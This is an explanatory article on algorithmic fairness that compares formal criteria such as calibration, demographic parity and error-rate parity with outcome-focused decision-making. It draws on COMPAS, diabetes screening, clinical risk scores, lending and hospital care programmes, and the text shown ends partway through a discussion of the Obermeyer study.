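# Outcome-focused fairness and formal fairness criteria in machine learning

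## What are the two ways of judging whether an algorithm is fair?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on computer predictions treat people justly. Banks use such predictions to decide on loans, judges to set bail, and doctors to choose which patients to test for a disease. Researchers judge the fairness of these systems in two broad ways. Some check whether the algorithm satisfies a formal rule, for example that it must make mistakes equally often for Black and white people. Others look at how the decisions affect people and ask whether a different policy would have led to better outcomes for them.

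The two ways of judging fairness can favour different decisions. Suppose a public agency has a fixed budget for free rides to court, and one racial group tends to live farther from the courthouse, so rides for its members cost more. In the United States, a judge will often issue an arrest warrant when someone misses a court date, which can lead to weeks in jail. An agency that wants as many people as possible to appear in court will favour the short, cheap rides and spend less per head on the distant group. If it must spend equally per head, it can provide fewer rides and more people will miss court. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) uses this hypothetical programme to argue against making equal spending a requirement. It does not argue that the agency should ignore the gap in spending. But an agency that adopts the rule at the outset never finds out whether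 the people concerned think equal spending is worth some missed court dates.

### Scores, cut-offs and decisions

Most of the algorithms in this debate only produce risk scores, which estimate the probability that a person has or will have some outcome, such as diabetes, a missed court date or a new arrest. Someone then decides what to do about the estimate, usually by following a threshold policy, which means acting only on people whose scores exceed a cut-off. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening as an example. Patients typically benefit from a test once their risk passes 1.5%, so a doctor who trusts the score tests everyone above that figure. The 1.5% cut-off comes from weighing the inconvenience of a test against the harm of a missed case, and it can't be derived from the scores alone, however accurate they are.

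Accurate predictions can also lead to poor decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) point out in the preprint of *Learning to Be Fair* that the people most likely to miss court are not necessarily the people a ride would get there, so an agency that gives rides to its riskiest clients may waste the rides. The same high score, even a mistaken one, can also hurt a person in one setting and help in another. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow judges to consult risk scores at sentencing, where a high score may bring a longer sentence, while the federal courts built a similar tool to guide efforts to reduce risk, where a high score may bring help.

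### The formal criteria

A fairness criterion is a formal condition that an algorithm must meet in any context to count as fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) sorts the many published criteria into two families. One limits the influence of traits like race on decisions, and the other limits the disparities that decisions produce between groups.

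Let A be a person's group, S the risk score, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for people who have it and 0 for people who do not. Let D be the decision, with D = 1 when the decision-maker acts. Then Pr(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the decision-maker acts, given that the person is in group a.

Blinding keeps protected traits such as race or sex out of the algorithm's inputs. If x stands for everything else on a person's file, then

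S = f(x), and never f(x, A).

Stricter versions also remove close correlates of the trait, or try to cancel the indirect effects of race on things like test scores.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups ("positive" only in the sense that D = 1, since the person concerned may hate the result):

Pr(D = 1 | A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | A = b).

A college satisfies statistical parity if it admits the same proportion of applicants from each racial group. Chouldechova considers this criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where regulations sometimes require it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

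Two kinds of mistake need separate names. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the decision-maker nevertheless selects, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the decision-maker passes over, Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1). Error-rate parity requires one or both of these to be equal across groups. For false positives the condition is

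Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b),

and the condition for false negatives has the same form.

Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. People with the same score must have the outcome equally often, whatever their group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s.

A judge who reads a calibrated score does not need to know the defendant's race to interpret it. Designers of educational and psychological tests have long accepted calibration as a standard, and they call a test that meets it free from predictive bias.

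### One cut-off, two groups

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. Two groups have 100 people each. Every risk score is exactly right, and the decision-maker acts on anyone whose score is above 50%. Group A has 50 people at 20% risk and 50 at 60%, while Group B has 80 at 20% and 20 at 60%.

In group A, the decision-maker selects the 50 people at 60% risk, of whom 30 have the outcome and 20 do not. Of the 50 people at 20% risk, 10 have the outcome and 40 do not. The decision-maker has therefore selected 20 of the 60 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 33%, and missed 10 of the 40 people with it, a false negative rate of 25%. The same calculation gives very different rates for group B.

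| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People with the outcome | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

The scores are calibrated, since 60% of people with a 60% score have the outcome in both groups, and everyone faces the same cut-off. Yet people without the outcome are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, and people with the outcome are more than twice as likely to be missed in group B as in group A. Demographic parity also fails, because the two groups are flagged at different rates. These differences arise from how many people in each group score well above or well below the cut-off, a problem researchers call inframarginality.

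### The COMPAS dispute

These criteria became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May of that year, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. The analysis followed 7,214 defendants for two years and counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black people and 48% of white people had received a score below 5. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

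Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It based its defence on predictive parity, a criterion closely related to calibration, which requires that the same share of people above the cut-off reoffend in each group. By ProPublica's own count, the shares were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that about 60% of higher-risk predictions came true for both races, but argued that the wrong predictions were unequally distributed between them. The two sides largely agreed on the data but disagreed about which figures should be equal across groups.

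Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward cases for the *Washington Post* and explained why both sets of numbers could not match across races at once. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. Overall, 39% of white and 52% of Black defendants did. If a given risk category means the same thing for both races and one race reoffends more often, a larger share of that race must fall into the higher categories. Some of those people will not reoffend, which raises the false positive rate for that race.

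Chouldechova put the point as an equation. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of selected people who have it. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people the decision-maker correctly selects p(1 − FNR)N. Each correct selection comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong selections by the (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome gives

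FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates (p), they cannot also share both error rates. In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if Northpointe had matched the PPV and the false negative rate across the two groups, the equation implies that the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

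Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores without a cut-off. Their first condition is calibration, which means that among people who score 0.6, for example, 60% in each group have the outcome. The other two are that the groups have equal average scores among people with the outcome, and equal average scores among people without it. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. In the invented example above, people without the outcome have an average score of 33% in group A and 24% in group B, although every individual score is correct.

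When one group has the outcome more often than another and nobody can predict it perfectly, calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold. A calibrated score can still produce equal error rates at a particular cut-off, provided that the people above it have a different average risk in each group, but then predictive parity fails. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

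Kleinberg and colleagues expressly made no recommendation about which criterion to give up. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in their newspaper article, thought it hard to call a risk score equitable if a score of seven meant different things for different races. But they also took ProPublica's finding seriously, and argued that because the errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, officials had an obligation to look for other policies, perhaps electronic monitoring in place of money bail. They warned, too, that rearrest may be a biased measure of crime where police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, in which case even the base rates are suspect.

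### Requirements and consequences

Looking for another policy while leaving the score alone was already a step towards the outcome-focused approach. Its advocates call it consequentialist, after the ethical position that only the results of an action matter. Card and Smith brought the term into the debate in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020), which they described as the first explicitly consequentialist critique of fairness definitions. Sharad Goel of Harvard, a co-author of the 2016 article, and his collaborators adopted the term for their own method. For the formal approach they at first preferred "deontological", the philosophers' word for an ethics of rules and duties. That is the main label in the preprint of *Learning to Be Fair*, but the 2024 journal version mainly uses "axiomatic", as does *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Economists and computer scientists who study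 the division of goods had long used "axiomatic" for the search for allocations with some desirable property, such as that nobody envies another person's share, but critics of the formal approach were the ones who applied the word to it in this debate.

Card and Smith describe the difference as two ways of choosing from all the policies an agency could adopt. A consequentialist picks the policy with the best expected results, while a deontologist first removes every policy that breaks a rule and then chooses from the rest. Removing policies can never improve the best available result and may worsen it. This alone doesn't show that the rule is wrong, because a defender can reply that the agency's measure of results leaves out what the rule protects. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept this in the 2023 paper. They consider it defensible in principle to hold that judging a patient by race is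 simply wrong, even where a race-blind test serves patients worse. But they object to adopting the rule without acknowledging that it can lead to worse results.

The outcome-focused approach can also take parity into account. An agency that provides rides to court can count unequal spending across groups as a bad result and weigh it against missed court dates. It can give parity a lot of weight, and the weight can differ between programmes. The axiomatic approach instead requires parity no matter how many more court dates people miss as a result. In 2019, Idaho legislators came close to enacting such a rule, with a bill that would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups.

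People who care about an algorithm's consequences disagree about which ones matter. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2019) would judge a criminal justice algorithm by its long-term effect on racial stratification. *Fairness, Equality, and Power*, by Kasy and Abebe, considers an algorithm's causal effect on inequality across the whole population, both within and between groups. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, compare the usual fairness criteria with the choices of someone who must design a society before learning their own place in it, and find the two approaches fundamentally different. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) treats prediction metrics as proxies and measures fairness by how much each group gains or loses from decisions. Card and Smith doubt that everyone could agree on any measure of value.

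"Axiomatic" is a poor description of some people who use the formal criteria. Chouldechova, whose equation helped make error rates famous, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kleinberg and colleagues thought it might still be important to know that a calibrated tool gives higher scores to one group's non-reoffenders, but they didn't ask anyone to equalise the scores. The standard textbook, *Fairness and machine learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, introduces the criteria together with their limitations, and its chapter *Relative notions of fairness* says they help to highlight differences between groups. On this view, a gap in error rates is a reason to investigate. Goel and his co-authors use it that way themselves. Speech recognition systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. Nobody would expect one group's speech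 to be inherently harder to transcribe, so the gap pointed to a fault, probably too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data. Diabetes risk does differ between groups, so a gap in error rates there is much weaker evidence that anything has gone wrong.

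## Why do common fairness criteria conflict with the best decision for each person?

An agency that buys one person a ride to court has less money for everyone else. Many medical decisions don't involve this tradeoff. For example, the United States could offer every adult a blood test for diabetes, so testing one patient takes nothing from another, and a doctor can do what is best for each patient. If a fairness criterion leads to worse decisions even in this setting, some patients are worse off and no one else benefits.

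### The best cut-off

Call the cost of a test c. It includes the price, the discomfort and the time off work. Call the benefit of early treatment b, which only a patient who has diabetes can receive, and let r be the patient's risk of having the disease. A patient with diabetes gains b − c from a test, and a patient without it loses c. Before the result comes in, the expected gain is therefore

r × (b − c) + (1 − r) × (−c) = r × b − c.

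The test is worth having when r × b is greater than c. Dividing both sides by b gives

r > c / b.

The best cut-off is the cost of the test divided by the benefit of treatment. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, so the cut-off is 2%. The 1.5% cut-off for diabetes implies a benefit about 67 times the cost.

Race doesn't appear in the formula, so two patients with the same risk should get the same decision, whatever group they belong to. Because patients don't compete for tests, the policy that is best for each of them also produces the largest total benefit. Some patients would miss a worthwhile test if the cut-off were higher, and some would have a test whose burden outweighs its expected benefit if it were lower.

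The derivation assumes that c and b are the same for everyone. If early treatment did more for younger patients, the best cut-off would be lower for them. Similarly, if treatment benefited some racial groups more than others, that could justify separate cut-offs. But those cut-offs would follow from b and c, and would equalise screening rates or error rates only by coincidence.

Judges deciding on bail can use the same formula, with the harm of detention in place of the burden of the test and the value of preventing a crime in place of the value of the treatment. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the cut-off is 50%. But detention harms the defendant and benefits other people, so this cut-off does not give the best decision for each person. In the 2018 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that most violence happens between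 people who know each other, so the harms and benefits of detention largely fall within one community. That supports the claim that the cut-off is best for a community, which is weaker than the claim that it is best for each patient.

### Three criteria applied to diabetes screening

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared three fairness criteria with the 1.5% cut-off in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. They used data on about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 from the 2011 to 2018 rounds of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US government survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. They excluded pregnant women and people of very low or very high weight. They counted people as diabetic if a blood test showed the disease or a doctor had ever diagnosed it. Diagnoses alone would have missed people who seldom see a doctor. A model trained only on diagnoses underestimated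 risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

They then estimated each person's risk from age, body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight for height) and race or ethnicity, and worked out whom a doctor would test under each rule. The results are calculations from survey data, and no patient's care changed. They also depend on the 1.5% cut-off being right.

| Rule | White patients | Asian patients |
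|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 1.5% | 76% get a test | 93% get a test |
| Equal screening rates (85%) | Cut-off of about 1% | Cut-off of about 2.5% |
| Equal false negative rates (0.7%) | Cut-off of 0.9% | Cut-off of 2.5% |
| Race left out of the score | About 9% get a test not worth having | Nearly 14% miss a test worth having |

A single cut-off violates demographic parity because a larger share of Asian patients than white patients have a risk above 1.5%. The shares for Hispanic and Black patients, 90% and 88%, fall in between. To equalise testing rates without changing the total number of tests, a doctor would test the riskiest 85% of each group. A white patient with a risk of 1.2% would then get a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits, while an Asian patient with a risk of 2% would miss a useful one.

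Requiring equal false negative rates has a similar effect. Under the single cut-off, the doctor misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Bringing both rates to 0.7% finds some of the missed white patients, but because nobody knows in advance who they are, the doctor must also test many white patients whose risk is too low to justify it. Among Asian patients who have diabetes, the share missed rises at least sevenfold.

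Blinding a model to race changes the scores but not the cut-off. Among people of the same age and BMI, Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans, so a score that ignores race is too low for Asian Americans and too high for white Americans. For example, the blind model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, so the doctor does not order a test, even though close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. A 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 gets a score of 1.9% and is tested, although only 1.3% of similar patients have the disease.

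### Inframarginality

In economics, the margin is the point at which an action is only just worthwhile. For diabetes screening, it is a risk of 1.5%, and whether a doctor treats two groups alike depends on whether both face the same margin. Error rates also count people far above or below the margin, so statisticians call them inframarginal. A higher false positive rate for one group could therefore mean that decision-makers held it to a stricter cut-off, or only that more of its members were at high risk. Researchers met this problem long before machine learning, when they looked for discrimination in mortgage lending and police searches.

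Better data will not usually remove the difference between groups' risk distributions. If the scores are accurate, a group's average risk score equals its base rate, so two groups with different base rates must have different distributions of risk, whichever inputs the designer chooses. More informative inputs spread the scores out towards 0 and 1 but do not change each group's average.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the COMPAS data from Broward County to show that false positive rates can be misleading. They built a model of violent reoffending and measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, so the model's predictions were about equally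 good for both groups. Yet at a cut-off of 25%, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Black defendants were also rearrested for violent offences more often (21%, compared with 12% of white defendants).

The researchers then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk people into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average score. Because the overall average was below the cut-off, more Black defendants fell under it as the groups grew, including many who would not have reoffended, and their false positive rate dropped. When it matched the rate for white defendants, the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. A court using these scores would satisfy the criterion of equal false positive rates, but the Black defendants it detained would not be the riskiest ones.

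A group's false positive rate can also fall when the group's situation gets worse. Suppose a court has detained 20 of the 60 defendants in a group who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 33%. Prosecutors then start charging minor drug offences that mostly involve this group, and the police arrest 40 more of its members, who pose no danger. The court releases all 40 before trial. The false positive rate falls to 20%, although the court treats the original defendants as before and 40 more people have an arrest on their records.

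Courts could equalise false positive rates without making the risk scores worse by using a different cut-off for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that, if 25% is the best cut-off for the Broward data, equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Some white defendants would then be detained at risks too low to justify it, and Black communities would face more crime by defendants whom the 25% cut-off would have detained.

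### What the theorem covers

In the later version, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this conflict is the normal case. If the best cut-off is strictly between 0 and 1 and risk varies continuously within each group, then for almost every set of group risk distributions, any policy that makes the best decision for each person violates demographic parity and has false positive rates that differ between groups.

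"Almost every" has an exact meaning here. If people can have only three combinations of characteristics and outcomes, a population is a list of three shares that add up to 1, and all the possible lists form a triangle. The populations that meet some exact condition, such as two of the shares being equal, lie on a line across the triangle. A line has no area, so a point picked at random from the triangle will almost surely miss it. With more combinations, the triangle becomes a shape with more dimensions, and the exceptions have zero volume. The theorem uses an extension of this idea to continuous distributions.

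The proof relies on exact equality being easy to break. Demographic parity requires the share of group A above the cut-off to equal the share of group B above it, and a tiny change to either distribution breaks the match. This also makes the theorem less striking than it sounds, because it doesn't establish how large the gap between groups will be. A regulator who tolerated small gaps could avoid the conflict in some cases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues maintain that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate criteria, but that depends on the data. In the diabetes study, the gap in screening rates between Asian and white patients is 17 percentage points, which is too wide for a modest tolerance to cover.

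Real populations are not drawn at random from all possible populations. Two groups may have the same distribution of risk because, for example, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. A single cut-off then satisfies both criteria.

### The costs and benefits of blinding

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a companion result for blinding. If race improves the risk estimates, and some people's estimated risks lie close to the cut-off, then no policy that ignores race makes the best decision for everyone. The same holds for sex. (Criteria that also try to remove the indirect effects of a trait throw away more information and usually cost more.)

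COMPAS risk scores, an example from outside medicine, ignore sex. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, against about 65% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point gap persisted across the scale. A judge who detains everyone with a seven or above therefore holds women to a stricter standard than men. Judges who knew about the difference could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

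Doctors have their own reasons to want race left out of risk scores. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes spending half an hour focused on a patient's needs, only to face the question "Black, White, or other?" on a computer screen. The doctor had to ask the patient or guess before calculating the risk of heart disease. The physician welcomes new heart-disease guidelines that use race-neutral scores.

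A score that uses race may encourage doctors and patients to believe in inherent differences between races, when much of the difference in disease comes from how people live and how others treat them. It may also reduce trust among patients who already have reason to distrust the health system, and patients who stay away from the clinic don't benefit from an accurate score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues take both concerns seriously and note that someone who cares only about outcomes could favour blinding because of them.

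The economist Charles Manski argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that leaving race out of a risk assessment lowers a patient's well-being whenever including it would change the best decision. Some doctors object that race is a social category, not a biological one, or want a plausible causal explanation before they will use it. Manski replies in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) that prediction needs only a statistical association, whatever produced it. He accepts that many patients take offence at the use of race, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let this stop efforts to make risk assessment more accurate.

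Manski's reasoning shows that some patients are worse off when a score leaves out race. Whether leaving it out is still justified depends on the size of that harm, which researchers have measured, and on how much trust a score that uses race would actually lose.

### How much accuracy is worth

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used the same health survey in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* to estimate the dollar value of the better decisions. They set the benefit of finding a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of a test, and assumed a test costs $100, including discomfort and lost time. Adding race to the score made the risk estimates much more accurate but was worth only about $1.50 per person on average: $7.77 for Asian patients, $1.60 for white patients, and close to nothing for Black and Hispanic patients.

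The gain is small partly because most patients get the same decision either way, from 84% of Asian patients to 97% of Black patients. Those whose decision changes are mostly close to the cut-off, where a test is worth about as much as it costs. For example, an Asian patient whose score rises from 1.2% to 1.8% moves from just below the cut-off to just above it and gains little from the test. The gain for Asian patients averages $7.77 per person overall, but nearly $50 among the roughly one in six whose decision changes.

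By the same arithmetic, the harm from equal screening rates is also modest. With a cut-off of 1.5% and a $100 test, an Asian patient with a risk just under 2.5% who is not tested loses about $67 in expected benefit, and a white patient with a risk of 1% who is tested loses about $33. No gain offsets these losses, but they are much smaller than the difference in screening rates might suggest.

The pattern holds for other diseases. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, studied decisions about statins for heart disease, preventive drugs for breast cancer and scans for lung cancer. They took the race-aware risk models that doctors already use and made a race-blind version of each by averaging its predictions across racial groups. Between 95% and 98% of people got the same decision from both versions. For heart disease, the race-blind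 model was worth as much as correctly treating 388 patients in every 10,000, and using race added the equivalent of two more.

Those results assume that the race-aware models are accurate and that everyone who would benefit can have the treatment. If a hospital must ration care, its cut-off may be far above the point where treatment becomes worthwhile, so a patient just below it misses a large benefit. Coots and colleagues considered a case where only people with a heart-disease risk above 12%, about a quarter of the total, could have statins. Using race was then worth about 80 per 10,000 to Black patients. They add that lost trust could justify leaving race out where the clinical gain is small, but they do not estimate how much trust would be lost.

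Recent clinical studies also differ on how much race matters. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, adding race and ethnicity raised the AUC only from 0.677 to 0.682. Race made more difference in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, where about 36% of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 21% of white patients. Without race, the model would have understated a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. The designers of the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations left race out to avoid suggesting that its effects are genetic, and offered an optional measure of deprivation by postcode. But a neighbourhood's average can be a poor guide to an individual resident's circumstances.

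Sometimes designers can replace race with better clinical information. The UTICalc calculator estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. If the risk is 2% or more, it recommends taking a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable. The 2018 version asked whether the child was Black, a question the 2022 version replaced with ones about earlier infections and how long the fever has lasted. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found that the new version came significantly closer to detecting infections equally often in Black and other children. It also changed the recommendation for 34 of the 112 Black children in the comparison, mostly from no catheter to a catheter. Yet the expected value of the children's outcomes barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale based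 on the costs of care.

The UTICalc study supports judging a model by outcomes as well as error rates, and its outcomes give little reason to prefer either version of the model. But the study's scale is based on what insurers and families pay, which may not capture a child's discomfort. With fewer than 300 children, the study could also have missed a small difference in outcomes.

Using race can also do harm if the recorded outcome is biased. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race to a model for emergency patients left its overall accuracy unchanged at 76.75%. But the share of admitted patients whom the model correctly identified fell from 54% to 43% among Black patients and from 49% to 39% among Hispanic patients. A change in error rates alone does not prove that patients would be worse off. But doctors decide whom to admit,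 so admission is not a direct measure of need. If they admit Black patients less often than equally ill white patients, a model that includes race can learn and repeat that pattern. Manski's point that association is enough holds only when the data record what the doctor wants to predict.

### Calibration is not enough

The race-aware diabetes scores are calibrated and lead to better decisions than the blind scores, which are not calibrated. But an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows that a calibrated score can still be used to carry out a discriminatory policy.

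Suppose a bank wants to refuse loans to Black applicants without using race. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default equally often, but Black applicants mostly live in postcodes where defaults are common. The bank therefore scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. In one such postcode, half the applicants have a 5% risk of default and the other half have a 35% risk, so everyone there gets a score of 20%. The score is calibrated, because 20% of both Black and white applicants in the postcode default. If the bank lends only to people with scores below 10%, it rejects everyone in the postcode, including the half who would have qualified if it had considered their finances.

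The bank loses money by refusing good customers, so a lender interested only in profit would have no reason to refuse them. Its policy resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A careless designer with no wish to discriminate could do the same damage by leaving out useful information.

Calibration across groups here means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. A score can meet this condition while ignoring information the bank has about each person. It can even rank people in reverse. If a designer subtracted every accurate risk score from 1, the new scores would still be calibrated in this sense, but anyone who used high scores to identify the riskiest people would select the safest ones.

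### Selecting the least promising

Requiring predictive parity, the criterion behind Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, can lead to strange decisions, even though the criterion seems modest when a tool already satisfies it. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the most profitable policy that meets this requirement. Sometimes that policy selects the people in one group with the lowest chance of success and rejects those with the highest.

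For example, a hypothetical bank earns $1 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $1 on each default, so it wants to lend to anyone with a repayment chance above 50%. Group A has 900 applicants, each with a 60% chance of repaying. Group B has 100 applicants, of whom 50 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 90% chance. Without a fairness criterion, the bank lends to everyone and expects to make $230. But 60% of borrowers in group A repay, compared with 75% in group B, which violates predictive parity.

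The bank can't raise group A's repayment rate, because all the applicants in that group are alike. It also can't reduce group B's rate by lowering its standards, because it already lends to everyone in that group. The only way to bring group B's rate down to 60% and still lend to both groups is to reject the 50 applicants in group B who are most likely to repay. The bank then expects to make $190.

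A bank ordinarily lends to people whose chance of repaying is above some minimum, but here it lends only to members of group B whose chance is below a maximum. Baumann and colleagues call this an upper-bound threshold and regard it as an extreme form of unfairness within a group, since every rejected member is more likely to repay than every accepted one. With other populations or profits, the best policy may instead set a higher minimum for the weaker group.

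Demographic parity and equal error rates never lead to this reversal. They may require a different minimum for each group, but within a group the best candidates still come first. The problem gets worse if the bank must also equalise the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. Baumann and colleagues show that simple cut-offs then no longer suffice, and that in every group but one, some people are rejected in favour of others who are less likely to repay. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann took such cases as a reason to question whether these interventions are appropriate at all.

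### When unequal error rates reveal a fault

Comparing error rates across groups is still useful when a task should be equally hard for every group, as in speech recognition, because a difference in underlying risk cannot explain a gap in those rates.

The same reasoning applies to software that classifies people's gender from photographs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that popular programs were much less accurate for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people, and least accurate for dark-skinned women. Skin colour should make little difference to how hard the task is, so the likely cause was a lack of dark-skinned faces in the training data, which developers can correct by collecting more photographs of dark-skinned people.

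For diabetes or reoffending, where risk differs between groups, an auditor can learn more by comparing outcomes among people with the same score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest predicting the outcome from both the score and the person's group, then checking whether including the group improves the prediction. If it does, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, as happens with COMPAS scores for women and men. Because of cases like the postcode bank, the auditor should also ask what information the designer had but did not use.

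More data from an under-represented group may not be enough if the designer leaves group membership out of the model. When the inputs predict the outcome in the same way for everyone, a model trained mostly on one group can work well for the others. Representative data matter most when the inputs predict the outcome differently across groups, which is also when leaving out group membership discards the most useful information.

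## Can a fairness criterion leave a disadvantaged group with less?

A fairness criterion meant to protect a group can reduce the number of places that group gets in a college or hospital programme. These programmes have a fixed number of places, so admitting one person means turning away another, whereas doctors could offer a diabetes test to everyone who would benefit from one. People disagree about who should get the places, and a fairness criterion can look like a neutral way to decide.

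### Places on a care programme

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated who would get a place under different rules. They used a synthetic data set that closely mirrors one academic hospital's records, with about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients, and assumed that the programme had room for about 1,000 of them (2%). A model that did not use race estimated each patient's chance of being "high-cost", meaning in the top tenth for health spending in a year.

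If the hospital enrols the patients with the highest scores, 758 of them turn out to be high-cost, and 205 are Black. A hospital worried about missing sick patients might instead require equal false negative rates, so that it enrols the same share of high-cost patients from each group. Under this requirement it can enrol at most 747 high-cost patients, and doing so reduces the number of Black patients enrolled to 113.

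Black patients in these data are more likely than white patients to have high costs, so more of them have very high scores. A hospital that enrols the highest scorers therefore misses a smaller share of high-cost Black patients than of high-cost white patients, which is another example of inframarginality. To equalise these rates, the hospital must raise the cut-off for Black patients and lower it for white patients. Some white patients then gain places, but the hospital finds fewer high-cost patients and enrols little more than half as many Black patients as before. Demographic parity leads to the same policy, and equalising false positive rates also reduces Black enrolment.

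Among women aged 25 to 34, the effect reverses. Black women of that age have lower medical costs than white women, so all three criteria increase Black enrolment. A hospital could apply a criterion only where it helps the minority group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that if the hospital wants to enrol more Black patients, it has no obvious reason to choose the exact number that makes error rates equal. It could choose a higher or lower number based on how many high-cost patients it would miss.

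Bail decisions show a similar problem. Baumann used the COMPAS data to find the best policy for a court that must satisfy predictive parity, which requires that the same share of detained people in each group would have reoffended. In nearly every case he tried, the court had to lower the cut-off for non-white defendants and detain more of them, and in some cases the best policy detained almost all of them. Requiring equal false positive rates has the opposite effect on the same data, because it calls for a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Whether a criterion helps a disadvantaged group depends on the criterion, the group's distribution of risk, and whether the decision is one that people want.

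### Cost in place of need

The 758 patients whom the hospital found in the reanalysis had high medical bills, but the most expensive patients are not always the sickest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much this matters at the hospital behind the synthetic data. The hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for its programme. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, medical bills and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

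The algorithm did not use race, and its scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

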